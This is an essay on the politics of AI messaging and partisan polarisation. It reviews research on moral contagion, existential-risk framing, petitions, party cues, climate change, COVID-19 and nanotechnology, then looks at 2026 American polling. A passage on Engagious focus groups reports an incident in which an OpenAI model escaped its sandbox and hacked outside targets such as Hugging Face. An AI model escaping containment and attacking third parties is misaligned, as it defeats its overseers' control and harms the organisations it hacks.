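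Brady and Van Bavel's *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes* reports five experiments with 2,498 people. Adding moral-emotional expressions to a political message made people more willing to share it, but political opponents saw people who shared such messages as less open-minded and less worth talking to. So wording that helps a message spread among supporters can make it harder to persuade anyone else.

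Mentioning political opponents seems to help a message spread even more than moral language does. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Each word that referred to the opposing side, such as a rival politician's name, was associated with about 67 percent higher odds of sharing, compared with 14 percent for a negative word and 10 percent for a moral-emotional one. On Facebook, posts about opponents also drew many more "angry" reactions. This evidence is also correlational, but the link with sharing appeared in all eight datasets.

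None of these studies analyzed posts about AI separately. If the results also apply to AI, a post that blames Trump or the Democrats for AI will be shared more than one that explains how a company tests its models. A politician would then have a reason to make AI partisan even while most voters of both parties agree about it.

Messages may also spread more easily when they blame a person. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a 2025 study of Chinese social media, found that moral-emotional language increased sharing when people blamed individuals for a problem. The effect weakened or reversed when the subject was a structural failure of governance. If the same is true of AI, "Sam Altman is reckless" would spread more easily than "competition makes every company cut corners", although many AI safety researchers worry more about competition. This is only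 one study, on platforms with their own rules and censorship.

### Why bad examples can beat good ones

In *The Toxoplasma Of Rage*, a December 2014 blog post, the American writer Scott Alexander asked why activists so often become known for their weakest cases. His first example was PETA, an animal rights group that had offered to pay the water bills of poor families in Detroit if they stopped eating meat. The offer disgusted many people and was in the news for days. Vegan Outreach, which Alexander considered much more responsible, worked on the same problem and was almost unknown.

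He reasoned that most people who learn about factory farming already dislike it, so animal rights groups need more attention, not more agreement. People agree with a sensible campaign but ignore it, so a group can get attention by being outrageous, though some people will then turn against the cause to spite the campaigners.

Alexander's second reason was that activists are drawn to doubtful accusations because defending one proves their loyalty. Believing an obviously true accusation doesn't prove loyalty, because opponents would believe it too.

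His main evidence was the cases of two black men killed by American police in 2014, Eric Garner and Michael Brown. Of white people with an opinion, 63 percent sided with Garner, whose death was filmed, while 73 percent sided with the officer who shot Brown. Garner died first, but Brown's death, in Ferguson, Missouri, was the one Americans argued about for months. Over that time, the share of white Americans who were confident that their local police treated the races equally rose from 35 to 52 percent. Support for police body cameras, which the protesters wanted, was already high and hardly changed.

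The title of Scott Alexander's essay "The Toxoplasma of Rage" refers to a parasite that passes between cats and rats and needs both. Alexander thought some memes work the same way. An insult from one side angers the other, whose reply then provokes the first. The quarrel reaches more people with each exchange, so each side helps spread the idea it thinks it is fighting.

This explains some quarrels well, but Alexander chose the examples himself, and they have other explanations. Ferguson also had weeks of protest and heavily armed police for television crews to film. Alexander conceded that the wording of the police question might account for part of the change.

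The data-centre revolt of 2026 contradicts his strongest claim, that only controversial things spread. About three quarters of midterm voters opposed a data centre in their community, but the subject still spread from town to town. People will talk about something they agree on if it is about to happen near their homes.

His argument fits the debate over existential risk better. In a 2023 *TIME* article, Yudkowsky called for an international ban on training very powerful AI systems, and wrote that governments should be willing to bomb data centres that violated it. Much of the discussion that followed was about the bombing. This gave readers who might have supported a treaty a reason to dismiss the whole idea, but it also introduced Yudkowsky to people who had never heard of him.

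### What people believe, and whether one fear displaces another

Critics of existential-risk warnings often say the warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. This is plausible if attention is limited, as Dawkins thought when he described memes competing for it.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about existential risk. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the writing would be similar across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various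 outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious each outcome was.

The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing these harms, but the later evidence for this increase was weak.

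The second experiment gave some evidence of distraction, as people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of hypotheses, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The third experiment, which was larger, found a rise of 0.11 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Overall, the experiments give the distraction hypothesis little support, although a small effect remains possible.

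In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but rated the two about equally serious if they happened. It seems odd to rate human extinction no worse than misinformation, and many participants may have given high scores to anything that sounded bad.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, takes the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That is nearly right for individual readers over a few minutes. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, points out that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A legislative committee with time for only one bill may have to choose between extinction and deepfakes, even if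 its members worry about both.

Belief in the danger is also a poor predictor of priorities. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters taken between 29 May and 3 June. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of voters listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI off that list, so only about 2 percent both expected extinction and listed AI. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction, hardly more than the 6 percent among all voters.

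"Don't care" is a harsh reading. Some of these people may think nobody can prevent it, or may have said "likely" to express a general dislike of AI. That dislike is common. In the Institute for Family Studies' January 2026 survey, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, 36 percent of American voters called AI "a big threat" and another 35 percent called it "concerning". Only 8 percent called it "exciting".

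A willing audience can accept much stronger warnings about AI. In March 2026 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why advanced AI could cause extinction, followed by about 35 minutes of conversation with a moderator. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports survey answers from 89 people before and after the event. Afterwards, their median estimate of the probability of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 70 percent, and 96 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. The subject clearly did not put them off, but people who choose to attend such a talk are not typical voters, and there was no comparison group.

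### Political statements and petitions

Surveys usually measure action by asking people what they would do. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, went a step further and offered people real petitions. In October and early November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. A control group read nothing. Each of the others read a three-paragraph statement by an invented politician about automation and AI:

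- The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology.
- The pessimistic politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced politician called the future uncertain and promised to do both.

Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue. The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene and whether the participant would sign an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition on Change.org. In the control group, 64 percent wanted intervention and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition.

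| Change from the control group, in percentage points | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentioned job losses as an argument | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Willing to sign, Americans only | −5.1 | −5.1 | +2.4 (not significant) |

Battiston and colleagues write in their abstract that politicising AI "reduces engagement in political mobilization", and they make the same claim in the subtitle. They are more careful in the introduction, where they attribute the fall in signing to the non-pessimistic statements, and the results support this version. The pessimistic statement had no clear effect on signing, with a margin of error running from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 3. The study therefore suggests that campaigners who warn about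 job losses increase demand for political action and probably do not harm recruitment.

The fall in signing came mainly from people who had no settled view of AI's effect on work. A politician who says the future is uncertain may give them a reason to wait.

It is also doubtful whether the experiment politicised AI at all. The invented politicians had no party, and 84 percent of participants said the survey was not politically oriented. Real arguments about AI in 2026 involved party labels, opponents and advertising.

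Stated intentions were a poor guide to how many people would sign a petition. Almost 43 percent of the whole sample said they would, but only about 3 percent did. Part of the gap may have arisen because the survey company allowed the petition link only at the end of the questionnaire. The researchers could not match signatures to participants, so they cannot tell whether any of the statements changed what people did. Of those who signed, 52 percent chose the balanced petition, 36 percent the pessimistic one and 12 percent the optimistic one.

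All three statements, even the optimistic one, raised support for regulation, redistribution and education by similar small amounts, so the greater demand for intervention did not turn into support for a particular policy. The effects on policy views had disappeared when the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later.

Battiston and colleagues suggest that results like these explain why politicians had avoided AI. That explanation was reasonable in 2024, when the parties' programmes hardly mentioned AI. But by August 2026, hundreds of American candidates had a position on AI or data centres, so whatever had made politicians hesitate did not last.

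### Jobs, children and extinction

The invented politicians talked about work and did not mention human extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of warning directly. It surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the ones most and least likely to make them act.

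Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, followed by those about inequality and mental health, and those about existential risk scored lowest. The three messages about children also scored more consistently than those on other themes, so a campaigner who uses that theme depends less on exact wording.

The paper is by staff at the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to make the public care about AI's risks; Blue State, a campaign consultancy; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that advises on technology policy. They want strong rules on AI, including rules against catastrophic risks, and argue that to win them, campaigners should begin with harms close to home. Their interests don't obviously favour this result, since a group worried about extinction might prefer to find that extinction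 is a popular subject. But they have a strategy to promote, and they state their findings more confidently than the data justify.

According to the paper's abstract, existential risk did worst "across all demographics". But in the paper's own breakdown, it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method also limits what the ranking can show. When people must choose among messages, one has to come last, even if all of them would move people to act. The study had no control group and didn't ask anyone to do anything. With only three messages per theme, one clumsy sentence can also lower a theme's average. This happened to mental health, which would have scored about zero, the middle of the scale, without a very poorly rated message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality. A high score also doesn't mean that people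 will act. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail.

**Avoidance of death reminders** does not explain the ranking well. According to terror management theory, people who are reminded of their mortality become defensive and cling to their existing beliefs. But weapons of mass destruction also kill people, and that theme did better. The strongest stories about children are about teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, and those stories should have failed too if reminders of death put people off.

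People underestimate exponential growth, and someone who expects AI to improve at a steady pace will find a sudden takeover unrealistic. But people weren't complacent about jobs, even though the same mistake should have made them so.

**People respond to what they can connect with their own lives.** Psychologists call this the self-reference effect. This explanation fits the ranking best, because nearly everyone has had a job and many people have children, but nobody has experienced a machine takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss a possible counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which alarmed Americans about a nuclear war that had never happened. They answer that people in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War.

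They acknowledge that they have no experiments showing any of these mechanisms at work on AI messages. A simpler explanation would also account for the ranking. Most people think extinction is less likely than job losses, and Hoes and Gilardi's participants likewise considered it less likely than immediate harms in general. It is sensible to act on the likelier danger. It is also easier to imagine a petition that protects children from chatbots than one that prevents extinction.

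Their strategy depends on what happens after people mobilise. They hope that anger about a harmful chatbot will lead to safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help against catastrophic risks, but they admit that campaigns could stall at a shallow measure such as an age limit. So far, the ballot measures of November 2026 support this concern, since they restrict buildings and not the AI systems inside.

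Campaigners have adopted the approach anyway. The Center for Humane Technology's *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*, a guide for candidates, links AI to prices, unemployment, energy bills and parents' worries about their children.

### What changed by the autumn of 2026

From September to November 2026, warnings of extinction, some from researchers at AI laboratories, reached presidents and voters. A campaigner relying on message tests from 2024 and 2025 would not have expected this. At least three explanations are possible.

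The first possible explanation is that the messenger had changed. A warning may sound absurd in an anonymous sentence but alarming from someone who builds the systems. Hoes and Gilardi used headlines, Battiston and colleagues used invented politicians, and Trippenbach and colleagues used sentences with no speaker. None of these studies varied who was speaking, so they cannot rule this explanation out.

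Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the American message-testing firm held in July and August with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to show which words they like. The argument for safety rules that worked with all four groups began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then described an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Only then did it turn to future catastrophes.

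In October 2025, people who warned about a loss of control had to ask the public to imagine it, but by the following summer they could describe a real incident. The self-reference explanation would predict this, and it resembles the history of nuclear power, where the idea of a runaway technology became prominent after a real accident. But focus groups are small, and the findings do not separate the effect of the incident from the effect of the order. Listeners might have liked the argument just as much if it had stopped before the catastrophe.

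Survey experiments may be poor at predicting this kind of change. They measure how an average person reacts to a few paragraphs read once, and in Battiston's study the effect on policy views had faded within two months. In a real campaign, people hear a warning many times, from friends as well as strangers. A message can also reach a president without appealing to the average voter, if a few well-placed people find it convincing. In a country the size of the United States, even a petition signed by only 3 percent of people would have millions of signatures.

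The change in evidence has the most direct support, because campaigners were already using the incident successfully before September. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the change in messenger, since an alarming incident also gives researchers at the laboratories a reason to speak and makes other people more willing to listen. The limits of survey experiments explain why the earlier tests gave so little warning, but not the timing of the change.

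The ranking of themes also held through the autumn. Warnings of extinction got attention, and in the spring over a quarter of voters already thought extinction was likely. But very few voters made AI their main issue in the midterms, and the ballot measures that passed dealt with harms close to home. The tests correctly showed that nearby harms are better at moving people to act, but they were a poor guide to whether a warning of extinction could become news.

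Researchers could answer more of these questions by repeating the October 2025 test with the same 18 messages. They could attribute each message at random to a laboratory researcher, a politician or nobody, and tell half the participants about the escaped model first. They could then count real signatures and match them to what each person had read, which would fill the largest gap in all these studies.

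## How party leaders divide a public that agreed

Unlike the invented politicians in Battiston and colleagues' experiment, real politicians belong to parties, and voters often respond more to the party than to the proposal. The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed this in *Party over Policy* (2003), using American students and two invented welfare programmes, one generous and one strict. When students saw only the details, liberals preferred the generous programme and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen added party endorsements, liberals approved of even the strict programme if Democrats backed it, and conservatives approved of even the generous one if Republicans did. Most of the students believed they had judged the details for themselves.

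Following a party can be reasonable. A voter with a job and children has little time to study AI regulation, and someone who has agreed with a party for twenty years will probably agree with it again. But if party leaders take opposite positions on a new subject, people who held the same opinion last year may start to disagree without learning anything about the subject.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

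The political scientist John Zaller gave the standard account of this process in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his model, a message changes a person's opinion only if the person receives it, which means both coming across it and understanding it, and then accepts it:

probability of a change of opinion = probability of receiving the message × probability of accepting it once received

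Whether people take in a political message depends mostly on how closely they follow politics. They then accept or reject it depending on whether it seems to fit their values and loyalties, and the speaker's party is the easiest clue to that.

In this invented example, nobody in either party objects to a new kind of AI system until the leader of one party comes out against it. Attentive voters have a 90% chance of receiving the leader's message, and inattentive voters have a 30% chance. Voters who receive it have a 60% chance of accepting it if the leader is from their own party and a 10% chance if not.

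| | Now against it, leader's party | Now against it, other party | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive voters | 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% | 45 points |
| Inattentive voters | 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% | 0.3 × 0.1 = 3% | 15 points |

So people who follow politics closely split first. If they are only one in five voters, a poll of all voters would find a gap of 21 points, less than half the gap among those who follow politics closely.

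If the leaders of both parties come out against the system, and voters hear and judge the two messages independently, opinion shifts a lot without dividing the parties. In each party, about 58 percent of attentive voters and 20 percent of inattentive ones end up against the system.

Zaller found both patterns in American opinion about the Vietnam War. In 1964, most leaders of both parties supported the war, and among both liberals and conservatives, people who followed politics closely supported it more than those who didn't. By 1970 the leaders had split. Attentive liberals had turned against the war, while attentive conservatives mostly still supported it.

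He also thought attentive people are better at noticing when a message conflicts with their values. Someone who barely follows the news may not know which party a speaker belongs to, or what that party stands for. If inattentive voters in the example accepted the other party's message with a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.1, the gap among them would shrink from 15 points to 6.

The model doesn't explain why leaders take the positions they do, and sometimes leaders are following their voters. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used repeated interviews with the same people to test whether voters follow politicians or politicians follow voters. He found that voters mostly choose a politician first and then adopt the politician's positions. This finding supports Zaller, but it may exaggerate how free leaders are, because a politician who expects supporters to rebel against a position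 may never announce it.

### Climate change

In 1988 George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In 1997, Democrats and Republicans still gave nearly the same answers when the pollster Gallup asked whether the effects of global warming had already begun.

| Year | Democrats who said the effects had begun | Republicans who said so | Gap |
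|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 52% | 48% | 4 points |
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 points |
| 2008 | 76% | 42% | 34 points |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 points |

In the autumn of 1997, President Bill Clinton and Vice President Al Gore, both Democrats, campaigned for public support before the international climate negotiations in Kyoto. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the campaign. Overall opinion hardly changed, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved apart. Zaller's model predicts this split when one party's leaders send a cue and the other party's supporters reject it.

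In later years, many Republicans who had accepted climate science came to doubt it. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, attribute this to a backlash against Democratic leaders. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls to measure climate scepticism up to 2014, by year from 1986 and by quarter from 2001. They then used software to search news coverage from the same years for possible explanations of changes in scepticism. Cues from party leaders, especially Democratic ones, were associated with these changes, including among Republicans. To test for causation, they ran an experiment with party cues on 3,000 Americans recruited online, and concluded that cues from the opposing party matter.

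In an essay for the Breakthrough Institute, an American environmental think tank, Merkley and Stecula argued that Republicans had heard about climate change overwhelmingly from politicians they disliked, who called it dangerous and urged action. Even the main conservative outlets' coverage was more mixed than the usual story of climate denial suggests. A Republican could become a sceptic without hearing a sceptical argument, just by seeing that Al Gore, a Democrat, was calling for action.

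The usual explanation for public doubt about climate change is that companies and conservative organisations manufactured it. *Climate change denial skepticism*, a review of the research, traces denial to conservative organisations and the energy industry in the mid-twentieth century, and describes how it later became part of some people's political and religious identities. *Understanding the Political and Psychological Roots of Climate Misinformation* (2025) also describes well-funded campaigns to cast doubt on climate science. There is good evidence that these campaigns existed. Peter Jacques, Riley Dunlap and Mark Freeman examined 141 English-language books published between 1972 and 2005 that expressed scepticism about environmental problems, and linked more than 90 percent of them to conservative think tanks.

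Merkley and Stecula accept that the campaigns took place but, as the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* reports, dispute that they directly reached or influenced the public much. The dates partly support them. By 1997, companies had been campaigning against climate policy for most of a decade, yet the parties' voters were still only four points apart. Republican belief then fell between 2001 and 2008, although the party's 2008 presidential candidate, John McCain, wanted to limit carbon emissions.

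But the campaigns may have worked indirectly. After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, its committees heard more often from scientists who doubted global warming. A Republican politician who wanted to oppose Gore in 2006 could therefore draw on experts and arguments that others had already paid for. Merkley and Stecula's method would tend to miss this influence, because news coverage can't show what lobbyists told legislators in private. Both accounts are probably right about different steps, with the campaigns giving Republican leaders a position and the quarrel between the parties persuading voters to adopt it.

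Backlash also explains only part of the gap. Between 1997 and 2008, belief as measured by Gallup's question fell by 6 points among Republicans and rose by 24 among Democrats, so most of the early division came from Democrats moving towards what scientists and their own leaders were telling them. Republican belief fell fastest after 2008, when Democrats controlled Congress and a bill to cap emissions passed the House with only eight Republican votes.

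Tesler's *Elite Domination of Public Doubts about Climate Change* (2018) compares several countries. The United States was the only one where interest in politics went with both more scepticism among conservatives and more belief among liberals. It was also the country where party leaders disagreed about the science, which fits Zaller's pattern, in which the most attentive people are the most divided. Tesler's survey experiment suggests that Americans would be less sceptical about man-made warming if more Republicans in Congress believed in it, but that agreement in Congress about evolution would not have the same effect. Politicians have less influence over opinions that have another basis, and people's views on evolution usually come from their religion.

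*Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) argues that climate is so exposed to party cues partly because scientists understand far more about it than most people can judge for themselves. Much of the argument about AI has a similar gap. Voters can't check whether a model might escape human control, so they have to trust somebody else's judgment, but they can judge a data centre's noise for themselves. If this gap makes people rely on party cues, party leaders should find it easier to divide them over existential risk than over a nearby data centre.

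### COVID-19 in Washington and Ottawa

Public opinion on climate change took more than a decade to divide, but American opinion on COVID-19 divided within weeks, when hardly anyone already had a view of the virus.

Green, Edgerton and colleagues (2020), in *Elusive consensus*, studied about 31,000 tweets about the pandemic that members of Congress sent between mid-January and the end of March 2020. They trained a program to predict the author's party from a tweet's words and date. The program's accuracy measures how differently Democrats and Republicans talked about the virus, because it would have done no better than chance if they had talked about it in the same way.

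The parties' messages differed most in mid-February, before most Americans had changed their daily lives, and they still differed in March. Democrats wrote about the virus more often and stressed the threat to public health and workers. Republicans wrote more about China and businesses. These are differences of emphasis, and a program can use them to tell the parties apart even when nobody in Congress disputes the facts. But a voter who hears mostly about hospitals will probably be more worried about the virus than one who hears mostly about China.

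Green and colleagues found that these cues matched a party divide in the public's early reaction, but they could not show that the cues caused it. The first large American outbreaks were in Democratic cities such as New York and Seattle, so Democrats also had more reason to be frightened in March.

In Canada, politicians from different parties responded to the same virus in similar ways. Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues (2020), in *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus*, collected 33,142 messages from 292 members of the Canadian Parliament between January and late March 2020 and read the 1,260 that mentioned COVID-19. None suggested that people were exaggerating the danger. Members of the three main parties recommended distancing and hand-washing about equally often.

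Canadian voters also agreed with one another. In a survey of 2,499 people in early April 2020, supporters of the Liberals, the Conservatives and the New Democrats did not differ significantly in how serious they thought the virus was or how much they kept their distance, once the researchers had accounted for ideology and personal characteristics. Ideology did make some difference, with consistently left-wing people rating the seriousness of the virus at 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1 and consistently right-wing people rating it at 0.71. A party could have exploited this difference, but no large party was doing so that spring. Merkley and colleagues warned that the agreement might erode as the costs rose. In early 2022, truck drivers blocked the centre of Ottawa to protest against vaccine rules, and some Conservative politicians supported them.

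A difference between two countries could have many other explanations, such as Canada's public health insurance or its less partisan television. Experiments can isolate the effect of the cue. *Politicians Polarize and Experts Depolarize Public Support for COVID-19 Management Policies* (Flores, Cole and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey experiment with 12,955 people in seven countries, including Brazil, Italy, South Korea and the United States, that varied who proposed a policy. Polarisation reduced support for policies against the virus, and the United States was not an outlier. People supported a policy more when it came from a coalition of politicians from both sides, or from experts with no party.

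State and local politicians also send cues. Heseltine, in *Polarizing Online Elite Rhetoric at the Federal, State, and Local Level*, collected over four million posts by American officials from January 2020 to September 2022, and found that federal officials were less likely than state and local ones to post about COVID-19. A study of Congress alone therefore misses much of what Americans heard about the virus from their governors and mayors. Such a study would miss even more of the argument about data centres, which began in town halls.

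### Nanotechnology

The Yale law professor Dan Kahan thinks scientific subjects rarely divide the public politically. People of every political outlook consider medical X-rays fairly safe, for example, and those who know more science agree even more closely. Someone who studies only climate change and COVID-19 could conclude that science always divides the parties. *Key Insight* (2013), Kahan's blog post for the Cultural Cognition Project, calls studying only disputes "selecting on the dependent variable." A researcher who does this can't learn what causes the disputes, because the same causes may have been present where no dispute followed.

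Kahan had himself studied a subject that looked likely to divide people, nanotechnology, which is the making of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules. In December 2006, when over 80 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about it, he and his colleagues ran an experiment with 1,862 people (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008, *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*). About 1,500 read only a short neutral definition. The other 350 also read one paragraph about possible benefits, such as better medical treatments, and one about possible risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles. Everyone then compared the risks with the benefits on a four-point scale, where higher numbers mean a more favourable view.

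The researchers expected people to read the same two paragraphs differently, depending on their values. They measured whether each person leaned towards individualism or community, and towards hierarchy or equality. People who admire private enterprise have a motive to think its products are safe, while people who blame industry for inequality have a motive to think those products are dangerous. Kahan calls this tendency cultural cognition.

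| Group | Definition only | Definition and both paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Individualists who favour hierarchy | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Communitarians who favour equality | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Conservatives | 2.66 | 2.71 |
| Liberals | 2.78 | 2.62 |
| Republicans | 2.66 | 2.74 |
| Democrats | 2.66 | 2.62 |

The extra information did not change the overall average, but it moved the groups apart. Liberals began with a better opinion of nanotechnology than conservatives and ended with a worse one. But the effects were small. The two groups at the top of the table ended about a quarter of a point apart, and the gap between Republicans and Democrats was too small to distinguish from chance.

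In a later experiment, the team attributed the arguments to invented experts with recognisable values. People tended to side with the expert who seemed to share their outlook, whichever position that expert took. When experts with different outlooks appeared on both sides, people's views converged. Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, concluded that nanotechnology was "poised to go down the same path" as nuclear power and genetically modified organisms, but said this was avoidable.

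Party leaders did not divide the public over nanotechnology. In 2006, 10 percent of Americans had heard a lot about it, and the share fell to 6 and then 5 percent in later polls, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Public Awareness of Nanotechnology Continues to Dwindle*. Researchers who questioned the same people repeatedly over three years found little sign of growing worry or division. Companies put nanomaterials into sunscreens and sports equipment, but no presidential candidate campaigned for or against the use of these materials.

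The experiment was probably right that people's values could divide them over nanotechnology. Its participants were all given a message, so nearly all of them received it. Outside the laboratory almost nobody received one, and no party leader tried to change that. Nanotechnology lacked both public attention and party cues, so the case can't show which absence kept the public from dividing. It does show that a tendency to divide may never turn into an actual division. Experiments and surveys that find such a tendency over AI therefore need to be read alongside evidence from politics.

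### How far apart American voters are on AI

The tendency does exist for AI. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about whom they expected AI to help or hurt, with questions on prices, product quality, and whether AI would assist workers or replace them. The researchers then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people by similar patterns of answers. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports that they found four groups. One expects AI to help workers and lower prices. A significant part of the public expects it both to replace workers and to harm consumers.

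These beliefs predict what people want governments to do. Those who see AI as a threat prefer policies that delay job losses, such as restrictions on automated systems, while those who are more hopeful prefer retraining and other help adapting. The beliefs also follow existing party lines, and Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could easily exploit them.

That conclusion, like Kahan's in 2009, is about what could happen. The survey can't show whether people's beliefs or their party allegiance came first. But AI differs from nanotechnology in the way that matters most to Zaller's model, because nearly everyone has heard of AI and politicians now talk about it constantly.

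Recent polls suggest that the partisan gap has begun to grow. In Axios's annual ranking of company reputations, based on a Harris Poll survey, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened. Forty-four percent of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 35 percent of Democrats.

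Party cues are a likely cause of the gap. It grew after Donald Trump, who supports the AI industry, returned to the White House, and his support may have reassured Republicans, put off Democrats, or both. A reaction against him among Democrats would resemble the backlash that Merkley and Stecula describe, with the parties reversed. Axios also points to age, which may account for some of the gap. Younger voters lean towards the Democrats, and 42 percent of Generation Z expected AI to harm job opportunities and wages for people like them, against 33 percent of millennials.

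Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards that prevent the use of its AI for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Yet its party gap in 2026 was 1 point, and it ranked 15th for reputation while OpenAI ranked 68th. If Republicans simply took their view of each company from the president, they should have turned against Anthropic. Perhaps they warmed to AI companies in general but cooled towards this one, and the two changes cancelled out. Or perhaps most people never heard about the dispute, so they had no cue to follow.

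People's use of AI is much less partisan than their opinions of it. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) found in a Gallup survey of American workers that 30.1 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans used AI frequently at work in the first quarter of 2026. Democrats are more likely to have degrees and to work in occupations where AI is useful. When Bloom and Makridis compared people with the same level of education, the difference was no longer statistically significant. When they also compared people in the same occupations and industries, Republicans were slightly more likely to be frequent users.

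Their one exception is fear of losing a job to AI. Through 2025 the parties' supporters did not differ measurably on this. By early 2026 they were 4.2 points apart, and differences in education and occupation did not explain the gap. The change is small, and one quarter's figure could be a blip. But the Harris Poll found a gap in the same direction, with 40 percent of Democrats and 32 percent of Republicans expecting AI to harm their career opportunities and wages.

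The table adds the spring polling that Saunders cited in his exchange with Kling.

| Measure in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View AI unfavourably | 56% | 33% | 23 points | Saunders |
| View AI favourably | 20% | 33% | 13 points | Saunders |
| Opinion of AI improved in the past year | 35% | 44% | 9 points | Axios |
| Expect harm to career opportunities and wages | 40% | 32% | 8 points | Axios |
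| Use AI frequently at work | 30.1% | 25% | 5 points | Bloom and Makridis |

All of these gaps are narrower than the 34-point gap on climate change in 2008, but most are wider than the 4-point gap in 1997. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the parties' supporters already differ on AI. Democrats also use AI more at work than Republicans do but like it less, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain their dislike.

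If party cues are driving the change, the gap should be widest among people who follow politics closely. Saunders's observation that older white Democrats are the most hostile to AI fits this, because older Americans follow political news more than younger ones do. If people were instead reacting to fear for their own jobs, this group should be less hostile, since many of them are near retirement or past it. This evidence is indirect, but a pollster could test the idea directly by asking the same people about their views on AI and how closely they follow politics.

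The midterm vote doesn't show that Democrats and Republicans want different rules for AI. Among voters who called AI crucial to their vote, 66 percent voted Democratic and 31 percent Republican, so Democrats won more of the people who care a lot about AI. But these were only about a quarter of all voters, and people who are angry with the party in power tend to call many things crucial. A Democrat who would have voted for the party anyway could also name AI as one more reason.

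On some questions, party leaders clearly don't divide the public. In GZERO Media's figures, supporters of both parties were about equally worried about AI, and the three quarters of midterm voters who opposed a local data centre must include many Republicans. Data centres resemble the version of Zaller's example in which both leaders send the same message, because candidates of both parties turned against them. That made it acceptable for voters on each side to be suspicious of data centres.

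American voters are therefore becoming more divided by party over AI, but they are not yet polarised. The gap is growing in how they feel about AI and AI companies, and it may also be growing in their fears about work. They still largely agree about data centres.

### Whether the leaders have divided

American party leaders disagree about AI more sharply than voters do, but both parties are divided internally, as Saunders's lists of names showed. Members of both parties have voted for state AI laws.

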